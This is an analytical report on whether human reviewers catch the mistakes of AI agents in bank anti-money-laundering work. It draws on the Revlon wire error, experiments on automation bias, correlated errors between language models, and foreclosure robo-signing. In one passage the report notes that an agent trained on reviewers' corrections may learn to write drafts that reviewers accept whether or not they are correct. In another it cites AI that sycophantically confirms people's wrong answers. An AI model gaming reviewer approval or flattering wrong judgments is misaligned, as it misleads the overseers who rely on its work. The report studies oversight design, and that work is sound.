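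The call works because the bank chose the number, so the investigator doesn't have to recognize a liar. This is fortunate, because software can now imitate a voice convincingly. An AI agent could in principle make the call, but a police officer may be unwilling to confirm a secret investigation to a machine, and would have good reason to wonder who was really calling.

### Law, trust and habit

US law doesn't require a person at the bank to decide how to answer a keep-open request. FinCEN's 2007 guidance specifies who may sign the letter but leaves the decision to "a financial institution", and the 2020 Act uses the same term. The FFIEC manual comes closer to requiring this by recommending that senior management and legal staff review accounts with repeated SARs. Britain's consent procedure differs because the criminal law applies directly to the nominated officer who releases the money.

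The main reason to involve a person in a keep-open decision is trust. A detective may disclose that an informant works at Perrin, but only to someone who will keep it out of the bank's general records. An AI agent that saved the conversation in the customer's file could expose the informant to everyone who can open that file. A bank could give the agent restricted storage for such notes, but the detective would have to believe that the restriction worked.

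Trust between a compliance officer and a detective can also cause problems. An officer who used to work with the detective may agree too readily to keep the account open, and an informal understanding leaves no record for an examiner to review. The written letter limits these problems, as would a short note from the bank explaining why it agreed. The note should record that the bank considered the victims, without repeating anything the detective said in confidence.

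Banks use people for other parts of this work mainly out of habit. Software is more reliable at searching for account numbers, copying statements and tracking when a letter expires. Governments are also trying to reduce the paperwork. In September 2025 FinCEN's director told Congress that FinCEN was looking for ways to streamline SARs, including better forms that would help both investigators and banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026).

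Automating the requests would be riskier. If a police department's software could read every new SAR and send a keep-open request whenever a bank planned to close an account, and the bank's software accepted every properly completed request, thousands of suspect accounts might stay open without anyone deciding that the evidence was worth the harm. Getting a lieutenant's signature and answering a banker's questions take time, which discourages the police from asking unless they need the account kept open.

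## Four-eyes control when an agent does the first step: Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment

Banks also require more than one approval for their own large payments. On 11 August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent about $900 million to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon after three people approved the transaction. A bank relies on the same kind of control when it has an officer approve an agent's work, although the Revlon payment did not involve financial crime.

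### Three approvals of one mistake

Citibank administered a loan to Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them to the lenders. On the day of the mistaken payment, Revlon meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest. Some lenders were also leaving the loan, and the easiest way to handle this in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank.

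In a February 2021 decision, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan explained what went wrong. The screen had three relevant fields, called "principal", "front" and "fund", and Citibank's manual told staff to enter the wash account in all of them. The contractor who prepared the payment filled in only "principal". Another contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in that one field was enough. The manager wrote in the approval email that the principal was going to the wash account.

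Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. The interest was supposed to leave, so the warning matched what everyone expected. Staff noticed the mistake the next day.

The second and third checks added nothing because each person compared the screen with the same wrong rule. They could have approved the payment even if they were honest, alert and unhurried. Suppose each of three people has a 10% chance of misunderstanding a screen. If their misunderstandings are independent, all three will be wrong about one payment in 1,000. If they learned the rule from the same source and are always right or wrong together, all three will be wrong about one payment in ten.

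A simpler control would have worked better. Citibank was about to send out more than 100 times what Revlon meant to pay, so a person or a basic program comparing the two amounts could have stopped the payment without knowing anything about the three fields.

According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), an appeals court in September 2022 reversed Furman's ruling that lenders could keep the roughly $500 million they had not returned. The court did so partly because "red flags" should have alerted the lenders to the mistake. By the article's count, five mistaken wires, each of hundreds of millions of dollars, became public after 2014.

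Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that the bank needed to automate, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Her conclusion is reasonable, since an agent that had read the manual would probably have filled in all three fields. But an error in the manual would have misled both the agent and a checker who relied on it.

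### What a second approval assumes

A four-eyes control assumes that the checker has independent evidence, different incentives from the maker, and the authority to refuse. All three change when the maker is an agent.

Independent evidence is the hardest to preserve. If an agent's summary of Calder's case omits the wire from Tavrin Marine Supply, a BSA officer who reads only that summary will find nothing wrong with it. Links to the source documents don't solve this, because they cover only what the agent included. The officer needs a list of the account's transactions taken directly from the bank's records, even if it is only a page long.

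Separate incentives matter because two-person controls are partly meant to prevent theft by forcing a dishonest employee to find an accomplice. An agent isn't paid, so this risk is smaller. But the manager who bought the agent may have promised to save time, and may also supervise the officer who checks its work, which gives the officer a reason to hurry. A system that learns from reviewers' corrections, as Co-Investigator AI does, may also learn to write drafts that reviewers accept, whether or not the drafts are right, if an unedited draft counts as a success. A bank could reduce both problems by having its internal auditors, rather than the manager, assess how well the officer checks the agent's work.

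Officers can find it easier to reject an agent's work because they don't have to contradict a colleague. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of 14 studies, report that junior nurses sometimes avoided asking senior nurses for a check because they worried about annoying them. But approving an agent's work may take one click, while rejecting it can mean writing a reason and rebuilding the case by hand as the queue grows. A bank could let the officer send a doubtful file to another investigator with a one-line note.

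### The errors that get through

If an agent gets a share *e* of cases wrong and the checker catches a share *d* of those errors, the share of cases that end up wrong is *e*(1 − *d*).

| Agent's error rate (*e*) | Share the checker catches (*d*) | Errors that get through | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 200 |
| 2% | 30% | 1.4% | 140 |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 40 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% | 70 |

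A bank can make fewer mistakes with a careful checker and a less accurate agent than with a careless checker and an agent twice as accurate. The agent's error rate, *e*, and the share of errors the checker catches, *d*, may also be connected, because people tend to check a machine less once they trust it. If a new agent halved *e* from 2% to 1% but the checker relaxed and *d* fell from 80% to 40%, the final error rate would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%.

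An average *d* can hide a serious weakness. Suppose half of an agent's errors are invented details and half are omissions, and the officer catches 80% of the invented details but only 10% of the omissions. The average *d* is then 45%, so 1.1% of cases end up wrong, mostly because of omissions.

The formula also leaves out the mistakes that checkers add. If the officer catches 80% of the agent's errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct recommendations, the final error rate is about 1.4%, not 0.4%.

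With two checkers, the formula becomes *e*(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂), where *d*₂ is the share of the errors missed by the first checker that the second one catches. Two checkers who each catch 80% of errors would leave an error rate of 0.08% if their mistakes were independent. If the second misses everything the first missed, *d*₂ is zero and the error rate stays at 0.4%. At Citibank, both *d*₁ and *d*₂ were zero for this kind of mistake.

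### What hospitals know about double-checking

Hospitals have studied second checks more than banks have, because many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. The evidence that double-checking reduces errors is weak. Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only thirteen relevant studies. Three were of good quality, according to Zhao and colleagues. One of these found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, one found none, and the other measured only whether nurses did the checks.

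The most useful study for banks is Westbrook and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers followed 298 nurses in children's wards as they gave 5,140 doses. The nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behavior had influenced the second nurse. These "primed" checks were no better than one nurse checking alone, and each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, according to the abstract reproduced by the website IVTeam.

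Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2020). This may be because nurses who choose to ask for a check have a specific doubt, or just more time. The study was observational, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Staff may also leave out most of a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven parts. More training doesn't always help. After one hospital retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure, the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a colleague who was free.

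A children's hospital in the United States had a better result when it made two-person checks of infusion pumps part of its routine before each procedure. The rate of these checks rose from zero to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors before they reached a patient.

Checking a dose is easier than judging a customer, because the dose usually has a right answer. A BSA officer who reads "recommend filing" before looking through the evidence is also primed by the recommendation, and so is less likely than a nurse to catch a mistake.

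### Three ways to divide the work

In the usual design, a person checks the agent's work. This is quick, and it works well when there is little evidence and the officer can see all of it, as when comparing a company number with a sanctions list. Its weakness is that the officer starts from the agent's answer, and experiments on automation bias have measured how much this affects people.

In another design, a second agent checks the first, and a person reviews only the cases on which the two agents disagree. This takes little staff time, but its value depends on how often both make the same mistake.

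Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

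In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same items. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time, this correlation implies that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The second model would therefore catch about 40% of the first model's errors (*d*), rather than the 92% expected if their errors were independent. If an agent made errors in 2% of cases and the second model caught 40% of them, errors would remain in 1.2% of cases.

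Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured something closer to *d* by planting 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

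A bank should at least avoid using the same model as both maker and checker. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Many of these questions also divided human readers, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable.

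Legal questions are closer to compliance work. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was less accurate (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%), but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A bank that sent every disagreement to a person would therefore have caught nearly all the mistakes, but the person would have had to answer at least two-thirds of the questions.

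Agreement between models is much stronger evidence on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never all wrong on 530 math problems, and were all wrong on only six of 198 hard science questions. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. This resembles Citibank's mistake, which also came from a shared convention rather than a slip. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

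So a second agent is a good check on whether the deposits add up to $101,000, but a much weaker check on whether to close the account, because that depends on what the customer will do next. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Software checkers also miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models compare doctors' notes with consultation transcripts. The models were good at recognizing notes with added or altered facts, but little better than chance when a fact was missing. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the better of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. A bank could apply this by having the checking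 agent list the facts in Calder's records before it sees the first agent's file.

Models from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much structure the writing of 38 models had in common. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. They haven't tested whether picking dissimilar models makes a system more reliable, but a bank could test candidate pairs on its own old cases.

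A second agent is most useful for checking decisions that no person would otherwise review. If an agent wrongly closes 40 alerts a year, a second agent that catches 40% of the mistakes would find 16. An officer who catches 80% would find 32, so the second agent would be a poor replacement for that officer.

In the third design, the person decides before seeing the agent's view. Zhao and colleagues recommend this order for nurses, who should check a dose against the original prescription before looking at a colleague's check. At Calder's bank, the agent would gather the records but hide its recommendation. The officer would decide whether to file, write down why, and only then see the recommendation. If the two disagreed, the officer could change the decision with a written reason or ask a colleague to decide.

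This approach gives the officer a real chance to notice something the agent missed, and the agent can still catch the officer's mistakes afterwards. However, the officer's evidence isn't fully independent if the agent chose the documents. The approach also takes longer. At 20 extra minutes per case, 400 cases a month would take another 133 hours.

A bank could limit the cost by using this design for difficult cases and a random tenth of the rest. The random cases would also show how much the agent influences officers. If officers agreed with the agent 98% of the time when they saw its recommendation first, but only 85% when they didn't, the recommendation would probably be changing many decisions.

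| Design | What the checker starts from | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks the agent | The agent's answer | The person may simply agree | Sanctions matches with clear identifying details |
| A second agent checks the first | The bank's records, if the bank sets it up that way | Both may make the same mistake | Large numbers of closed alerts |
| A person decides first | The evidence | Takes longer, and the agent may have chosen the evidence | SARs that depend on an explanation |

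### Whether software can be one pair of eyes

None of the main US, UK or EU rules on suspicious activity reports or sanctions appears to specify whether software can count as one of the two reviewers in a four-eyes check. The rules generally don't require two approvals for a single report, so banks set this control themselves. The OCC came closest to addressing the question in its 2019 letter on structuring reports, but it accepted that some reports could be filed without a manual reviewer, not that software could be the reviewer.

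EU banking law requires at least two people to direct a bank's business, but this rule, often called the four-eyes principle, concerns senior managers rather than individual cases. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires two people to check some machine outputs. "At least two natural persons" must generally have separately verified a match from remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. By contrast, Article 76(5), the EU rule on account closures, doesn't specify how many people must intervene.

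A bank can therefore usually treat an agent as the maker and a person as the checker, but it risks changing the control without changing the policy. Before Calder's bank had an agent, an investigator would have read the statements and a BSA officer would have approved the report. If an agent replaces the investigator, the bank can still call this a four-eyes control, even though it has removed the person who read the statements. Its policy should specify how many approvals must come from people and which of those people must open the records.

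## Whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes: the experiments

An officer who opens the records may still miss the agent's mistake, so a bank needs to know *d*, the share of mistakes its reviewers catch. It can't learn this by asking them what they think of the agent. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), analysts who look for money mules (people who move stolen money for criminals) reported that AI-written narratives helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible, but a wrong narrative can also be plausible.

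The closest measurements come from experiments with payment-fraud analysts, bank staff and doctors.

### Fraud analysts with a risk score

The same three professional fraud analysts took part in two experiments involving Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They reviewed card payments to an online retailer, whose software approved the safest payments, declined the riskiest and left the uncertain ones to people. The analysts first saw only the transaction data. Later they also saw the software's risk score, and then an explanation listing the six factors that most influenced it.

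*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the real rate of fraud among uncertain payments, 15%, and also let the analysts refer a payment to a senior colleague.

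| | 50% fraud, data only | 50% fraud, with score | 15% fraud, data only | 15% fraud, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Fraud caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Legitimate payments declined | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Seconds per decision | 59.5 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 51.3 |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments. In the first, it also brought their accuracy to about the level of chance. In the second, their accuracy improved, but only because they declined fewer legitimate payments; they still missed half the fraud.

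The analysts also became more confident with the score. They were sure of 24% of their decisions, up from 12%, and referred 2.2% of payments to a senior colleague, down from 5.9%. This effect should worry a bank, because fewer doubtful cases would get another look even though the analysts were no better at finding fraud.

The explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their decisions. With one type of explanation, they were sure of 36% of their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried explanations based on irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp. The analysts could tell that these explanations were poor, but their results were similar to those with the other explanations.

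Three analysts is a very small sample. They always saw the data without the software's score first, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. The software gave a score rather than a recommendation, and the totals don't show what the analysts did when the score was misleading.

### Bank staff who ignored good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each person chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The bankers were lending about €4.30, which the borrower had invested and tripled, and their pay depended on how much one of the borrowers they had chosen gave back.

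Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favored men and Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants chose the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, even when it rated that applicant two grades higher. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to reject a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and see it as the opposite of automation bias.

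But the participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. Reviewers can therefore reject much of an AI's good advice and still be swayed by its biases. A committee that often overrules its AI agent on customer exits may wrongly assume that the agent has little influence. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

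The experiment provides less evidence about whether reviewers catch factual mistakes. The generic lending model was more accurate than the fair one (92% compared with 85%). Participants also had only a few facts about each applicant and no documents to investigate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people accept an AI's wrong advice and how often they override its correct advice. The AI's advice was wrong 25% of the time. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Overall, they overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of what they overrode was correct. At most 64% of their final decisions were right, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

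### Doctors who reviewed a language model's work

A BSA officer usually reviews a written draft, as primary care physicians did in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. The physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, and some of the drafts contained errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, epocrates reports.

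Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, unlike the software checkers the team tested. This encouraging result may not apply to a long investigation, because a reply to a patient can leave out only a few important things, and a doctor knows what they are. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in legal work, the only way to find an omission is to redo the AI's work. Reviewing Calder's file, with its one unexplained wire, is more like that legal work.

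In another experiment, doctors trained in AI still did worse when its advice contained errors. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

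That gap is an average over all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered the physicians' scores by about 28 points in the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The model is now old, but its age matters less than it would in a test of the model's own mistakes, because the researchers planted the errors.

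An earlier experiment on radiologists had produced even worse results. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

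| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped radiologists, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. Later research suggests the harm is real, though. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

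Human review worked much better in a legal experiment. A court may grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but the claimant's papers still have to meet requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked these requirements with an AI's recommendations. They generally did better than people working without the AI, or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Wrong recommendations misled some of them, but correct ones helped more.

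One likely reason is that each recommendation concerned a single requirement, which a reviewer could check against the papers. Whether to report Calder is a much broader question. A bank could instead ask the officer whether any record supports the owner's explanation, whether anything suggests that he knew about the $10,000 form, and whether the wire makes sense for a tile importer.

### Why rare mistakes are harder to catch

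In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues documented that people miss a larger share of targets in a visual search when the targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same effect in experiments on labeling data for AI. In one experiment, participants missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items.

Combining several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but it didn't help in that case. If three reviewers each miss 55% of targets independently, a majority vote misses 57%. A bank's exit committee can therefore be less reliable than its individual members if they all tend to overlook the same rare problem.

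Most alerts are false, so few customers in a bank reviewer's queue are criminals. A good agent is also seldom wrong, so few of its recommendations need correcting. The AI was wrong more often in the experiments, with error rates of 25% in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 30% after the first ten mammograms in the radiology experiment, and 50% for the misled physicians in Pakistan. If a bank's agent is wrong 1% of the time, an officer who reviews 40 recommendations a day will see a mistake about once every two and a half days.

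Questioning a reliable agent less is partly reasonable. Suppose a detail in a file is ten times as likely to appear when the agent is wrong as when it is right. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time, this detail raises the chance of a mistake to 81%, and the officer should probably disagree with the agent. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the chance rises to only 9%.

The officer would then usually be right to agree, but a 9% chance of missing a crime may well justify another half hour with the file. That is another reason to let officers refer a doubtful file to a colleague, as Amarasinghe and colleagues let their analysts do.

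When mistakes are rare, a bank that judges reviewers by accuracy alone may also favor careless ones. In the test with 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts managed with or without the score. The problem is worse with a more accurate agent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An officer who approves them all without reading them is right 99% of the time. An officer who catches five of the mistakes but wrongly rejects 2% of the sound recommendations is right 97.5% of the time.

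In June 2026 Crosman called bank leaders' worry about bored reviewers "automation complacency". The labeling experiments support that worry only indirectly, because participants were looking for targets, not checking an AI's advice. Participants also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so officers reviewing a good agent's work may spend less time on needless overrides.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

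People may accept wrong advice for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. Wrong advice made the 223 health professionals in the experiment less accurate than they were with no advice, which is consistent with anchoring. An officer who reads "no report needed" at the top of Calder's file may assume the deposits are ordinary shop takings and never ask why each is below $10,000.

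An AI's good record adds to the problem by building trust. All the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, so the experiment can't show how much those ten mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. Those with a more favorable view of AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

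The same experiment found that people corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. This is probably the most important result for banks, which can easily make it laborious to disagree with the AI without meaning to. People also defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Banks should therefore expect reviewers to catch fewer mistakes in decisions about customer exits than in sanctions matches, where an officer can compare two birth dates.

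Language models may make matters worse because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. There is stronger evidence on explanations, which made the fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and showing the model's reasoning didn't restore it.

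The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Amarasinghe and colleagues had three analysts review about 3,500 payments. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud when they first saw the score, about 40% with the three standard types of explanation, and 30% with the irrelevant explanations, which came near the end. Fatigue may explain the decline, but so could the explanations or chance, and the researchers considered the overall results similar.

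### Remedies that researchers have tested

Hiding the AI's answer can prevent people from relying on it, but they also lose its help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong. One group of people saw the AI's top two answers. On the questions the AI had answered correctly, this group was 17.4 percentage points more accurate than people without help. On the questions the AI had got wrong, the group was 5.3 points more accurate, but that difference could have been due to chance.

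Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. This group showed less sign of over-reliance. But on the questions the AI had answered correctly, it was 25.1 points less accurate than the group that saw the answers, which put it about 8 points below people without any help. On the questions the AI got wrong, it did about as well as the group that saw the answers.

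Officers who decide before seeing the agent's recommendation, as described earlier, would lose less of its help. The risk is that the agent may then agree with an officer who is wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI. They failed to adopt correct advice only 3.9% of the time overall, but 64.5% of the time when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reports a similar warning to banks that AI can reinforce bad decisions. An agent should therefore produce its recommendation before it receives the officer's decision.

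Showing reviewers how sure the AI is has had mixed results. When analysts saw the fraud score, a rough measure of the AI's confidence, their accuracy fell by 11 points in one experiment and rose by 5.6 in the other. The score didn't significantly increase the share of fraud they caught in either experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, more detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

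None of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they have to write down their reasons or rotate between different kinds of work. Both ideas are sensible, but a bank shouldn't count on either to raise *d* until it has measured the effect. The experiment with 2,784 people better supports making it as easy to correct the agent as to approve its work, which is also cheaper.

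### How far the results apply to investigators

Many experiments on automation bias used people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who try to finish many tasks quickly. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks close to their real jobs.

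Even some training may help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on tasks in which an AI sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy tasks, the cadets followed the wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

These are good reasons to expect investigators to do better than the average participant, but expertise in a subject isn't the same as skill in using AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the teams that were best at answering questions weren't the best at judging when to accept help, and some strong teams ignored good advice. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

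Investigators also work under conditions that most of these experiments left out. They can phone the customer, ask a colleague or take another day, which should help them catch mistakes. But they rarely find out whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained about the same lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

A bank that hasn't tested its own officers would be prudent to assume they catch between a third and a half of an agent's mistakes. That range is a judgment based on the physicians who reviewed drafts, the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and the most experienced radiologists. The legal experiment suggests officers can do better if the bank asks them narrow questions. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, officers would miss 50 to 67 of them, compared with 20 if they caught 80%.

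A bank can't find its own figure by looking at one bad approval, because a single decision can rarely prove automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out. An officer who wrongly agreed not to report Calder might have trusted the agent too much, or might have read every page and believed the owner.

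## Sign-off under volume pressure: foreclosure robo-signing and U.S. Bank's alert caps

Reviewers also miss mistakes because they have no time to look for them. Two American banking scandals had this cause, and neither involved a compliance agent. At several large mortgage companies, employees swore to the truth of court documents they hadn't read. U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts it reviewed at what its investigators could handle.

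### Four hundred signatures a day

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to foreclose, which means taking a home because the borrower has stopped paying. An employee of the lender, or of the servicer that collects the payments, often swears an affidavit stating who holds the mortgage and how much the borrower owes. The employee claims to know these facts personally or to have checked the company's records. Judges often decide the case on the affidavit without a trial, so it takes the place of a witness's testimony in court.

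Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for the servicer GMAC Mortgage. According to *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), his sworn testimony in a Maine case, he received about 400 documents a day, or 6,000 to 8,000 a month. Outside lawyers drafted them, and his team of 14 printed them and stamped his name on them. Stephan checked the amounts owed against GMAC's computer system. He didn't read every paragraph or inspect the exhibits, and he agreed that he didn't know whether the rest of an affidavit was true. After he signed, his staff took the documents to a notary, who should have watched him sign.

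Stephan testified that he checked the figures in every affidavit and spent five to ten minutes on each. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. Some of the 400 were deeds and other papers, but even 100 affidavits would have taken more than an eight-hour day. He must have worked much faster than he thought, or skipped some of the checks. A bank that wants to know how long its reviewers spend on a case should therefore measure the time rather than ask them.

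Some Wells Fargo employees signed as many as 600 documents a day, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). HUD, the federal housing department, insures many mortgages. The inspectors found robo-signing, or signing without checking the facts, in all 14 foreclosure files they reviewed.

In March 2008, Wells Fargo's managers cut the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 1–2. Signers received the day's documents at 9 a.m. and had to finish by noon. A manager's email encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes for this, but they often had more than 100 affidavits, which would have left less than 18 seconds per affidavit.

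A Wells Fargo manager planned a two-week study in which her staff would read and verify each foreclosure affidavit, to show how many people the job needed. Unsigned affidavits piled up within days, and her superiors ordered her to stop the study and go back to signing without reading.

Bank of America set its document staff a standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or 73 seconds each, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Quality-control staff testified that they focused on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. One manager signed nearly 47,000 documents in two years. When a government lawyer asked whether she had verified the amount owed in one, she answered that "the process at the time was just to sign the document".

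### How a sworn statement became a production step

An affidavit is useful only if the person who signs it knows the facts. The servicers had split the work among lawyers, clerks, signers and notaries, and each group could assume that another had checked the facts. Stephan relied on the outside lawyers. A Bank of America manager relied on a vice president who told her that someone had verified the information. At Chase, Beth Ann Cottrell testified that she had no personal knowledge of her own but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*.

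Once signing no longer involved checking, managers could treat it like any other clerical task. In performance reviews, Bank of America graded employees on how fast they notarized documents, alongside printing and stapling. Wells Fargo gave people the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so they could sign. Lawyers complained immediately when an affidavit was late, but they couldn't tell by looking at one whether the signer had read it.

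Stephan's pay didn't depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company policy. A bank could get the same result from a conscientious BSA officer if an agent prepared 400 reports a day and the bank's procedure was to approve them by evening.

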